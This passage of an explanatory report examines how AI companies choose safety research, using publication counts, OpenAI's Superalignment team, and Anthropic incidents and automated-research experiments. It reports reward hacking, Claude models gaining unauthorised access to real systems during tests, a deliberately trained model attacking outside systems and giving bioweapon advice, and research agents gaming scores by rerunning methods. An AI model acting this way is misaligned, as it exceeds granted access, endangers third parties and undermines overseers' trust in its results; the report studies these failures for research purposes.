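Critics also complain that funders urgently ask for applicants and then reject most of them. Coefficient Giving says that generalist grantmakers can start straight after university, although it can take on only as many beginners as its experienced staff can supervise. One critic observed that the four recent graduates it gave as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to prove a bias, but Coefficient Giving says it cannot find enough grantmakers, so it has good reason to search more widely.

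## How AI companies choose their safety research

AI companies employ many of the safety researchers whom charities would like to fund, and these researchers do not usually apply for grants. Their managers decide how many people work on a problem and how much computing power they get, and can change these allocations within weeks. The managers weigh safety research against everything else the company could do with the same staff and chips.

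### What a company gains from safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes how usefulness, reputation and regulation give companies commercial reasons to study safety.

Some safety research also makes products more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so even a company that did not care about safety would pay for it.

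Safety research can also help a company attract customers and staff, or avoid the kind of embarrassment Microsoft suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Outsiders now publish safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI used a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. A company that wants a better grade therefore has a reason to run more tests, even if it needs other research more.

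Regulation can encourage or discourage research. A law that requires safety tests gives companies a reason to develop them, but also to make them easy to pass. Companies may avoid "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as deceiving people, in order to study it. Publishing such work could encourage stricter laws. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own researchers had shown that its products could deceive people.

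Companies also place demands on themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards as those abilities grow. If a company promises tighter security for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, it urgently needs a way to test for that ability and must have the security ready in time.

Delaney and colleagues left out staff members' convictions because they could not tell how these would affect the choice of topics. But they suspect that Anthropic published most of the companies' papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, more because of its values and history than because of commercial incentives.

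### Eighty papers from three companies

To find out what the companies were studying, Delaney and colleagues collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and they searched a large online archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept papers about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, then read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the best-fitting category.

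| Topic | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when answers are hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out what a model's internal computations mean | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
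| Honesty | Make models report accurately what they have learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find ways to build AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Study models with deliberate faults | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Prevent harm even from a model that works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

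Human feedback and interpretability made up nearly two thirds of the papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer human feedback methods that already worked, like RLHF, to speculative ones like debate, in which two models argue and a person judges.

They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and multi-agent safety unless governments, charities or universities paid for the work. Safety by design might take many years and mean abandoning the methods that companies use now. Companies may have less reason to work on multi-agent safety than on preventing accidents that their own systems cause alone, because when two companies' systems cause an accident together, each can blame the other.

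A topic could have a count of zero even though people were working on it. Google DeepMind had a team studying how AI systems interact, but the search missed its relevant papers, for instance because the title lacked the right words or the first author worked elsewhere. By 2026 companies were publishing more on these interactions. Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) found more effective solutions than single agents but behaved worse.

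### What newer counts add

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that included harm from products already in use. It found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies and 795 from six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

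Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives. A company that showed its chatbot was misleading patients could lose customers and help anyone suing it. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so company incentives cannot be the whole explanation. University researchers also lack data, because only the companies can see how people use their products.

Academics neglect some of the same technical topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were about interpretability, 45 about multi-agent safety, nine about control and five about model organisms. Google DeepMind had an author on more of these safety papers than any other company, but on only 107 of the 2,328.

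These counts cover only published work, and counts of conference papers also miss the blog posts and reports in which much safety work appears. Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* found that safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader then pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety studies appear, and Finke accepted the correction.

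Secrecy also distorts how much of a company's research appears to be about safety. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 400 projects to make its models more capable. If it publishes 60% of the safety projects and 5% of the others, outsiders will see 60 safety papers and 20 other papers. Safety will seem to be 75% of the company's research when it is 20%. Companies also keep some safety work secret, because a paper on resisting attacks could help attackers.

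### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six people familiar with the team's work, speaking anonymously, told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

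One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had settled what the 20% meant. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023. The team could get 20 units every year for four years, or 20 units in total, which is only 5 a year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, even 20 units a year would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter, so a four-year programme depended on managers continuing to support it. Sutskever could argue the team's case, but in November 2023 he voted to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse, although one said it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned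 its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research.

The Superalignment team had a public promise of support, but unlike HHMI's investigators, it could not rely on that support when planning an experiment for the following year.

Some of the Superalignment team's research continued at a competitor after OpenAI closed the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the other safety researchers who left OpenAI. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model smarter than themselves. Leike and Kirchner returned to this problem with Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

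### When incidents set the agenda

Events can quickly change a company's priorities. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because of signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a training task without doing what the task requires. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use.

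Early that month, Anthropic also began a company-wide effort to improve security. Its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using many more AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their previous work only after meeting set criteria, and most had met them by early summer.

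Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers while reporting Anthropic's response to later incidents, but they had moved months earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AISI reported another incident five days later.

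Anthropic then paused some tests, and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It also trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had exploited or could exploit, to see whether reward hacking led to worse behaviour. In simulations, this model attacked outside computer systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model had not behaved as badly before this training, which is good evidence that the training made its behaviour worse. But the experiment used an unusually bad set of tasks, so it does not show how much reward hacking contributed to the real incidents.

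This was a model organism, a type of research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid, though they allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method. The incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to find out what had gone wrong and show that it was responding.

Anthropic moved its engineers and ran this experiment in response to events, not a benchmark score. Events can also be a poor guide, because they draw attention to the last failure rather than the next one. Anthropic admits that its spring security work did not cover tests run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened. It had already described the two faults it now blames, but the incidents made them urgent. Models explained away evidence that a situation was real, and they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. All of this is the company's own account, though it planned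 an independent review of the incidents with METR.

### Research by AI agents

Companies have begun to use AI agents as safety researchers. Anthropic wants to know whether models, which now help develop their successors, can also speed up safety research (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Agents can try hundreds of ideas but need a way to tell which ones worked, so problems with a score are much easier to give them. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces measurable faults such as political bias.

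In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and a small model that showed each one. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy the answers of a stronger model.

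The agents' score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result they closed. A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault, and their overall score was the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives:

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4

The ordinary average would be 0.5. The geometric mean therefore gives less credit to an agent that improves one benchmark and neglects another.

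Across the ten faults, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic. The top method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues trained on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

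Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The agents tested about 150 methods per fault and learned from the results, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' best score was also partly luck, like the best score among Meta's 27 chatbot versions. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would overstate their performance by about 2.6 standard deviations on average.

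Anthropic's summary highlights that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for people. But the human figure is the average of the human proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But all ten of the chosen methods still made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, because the check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. Anthropic's statement that the methods worked without degrading capabilities is therefore too strong.

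A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed cheating that the agents did not reveal in their written reasoning.

The agents also rarely tried anything very different from published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single known technique. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results, so better human suggestions might not help much on this kind of problem.

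The study's low cost may affect companies' priorities more than its scores do. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, while each human researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, which would pay a researcher for less than a day. If scored problems become this cheap to study, managers will be tempted to choose more of them. Managers could instead leave that work to agents and move people to problems without a score, as Wen and colleagues hope.

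### Measurable and conceptual problems

Some researchers worry that safety research already concentrates on questions where progress is easy to show. Progress is harder to measure on conceptual problems, such as how a person could tell whether a model that knows more than they do is telling the truth. A researcher might spend two years on this problem and have only an argument that others dispute. In the same time, a colleague could publish several papers on reducing sycophancy, although some of the benchmark gains would have come anyway as models became more capable.

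The paper counts are consistent with this worry. Only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers were about agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to prefer research that is likely to succeed and produce results quickly. But a low count does not prove neglect, because researchers may avoid a topic when they see no way to make progress on it. MIRI, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. MIRI is a non-profit, so pressure to sell products cannot explain its decision.

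The case for measurable work is that it exposes mistakes. An error in an argument about future AI can go unnoticed for years if no experiment could contradict the argument. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. In a 2025 research agenda, Anthropic likewise said that working with the staff who build its safeguards would quickly show whether its methods worked. Without the hidden benchmark in the automated study, for example, Chen and colleagues might not have learned that training on a single test failed to generalise.

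Feedback only corrects mistakes about things that somebody measures. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where results are easier to measure. None of this evidence shows how a company should divide its staff, because nobody has compared the long-term results of different ways of dividing them.

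The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model much smarter than themselves. The Superalignment team tested part of that question by using a weak model in place of the people. Their experiment produced a score, so agents could later work on the problem. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks while agents search for methods, so someone will still have to decide which faults are worth measuring.
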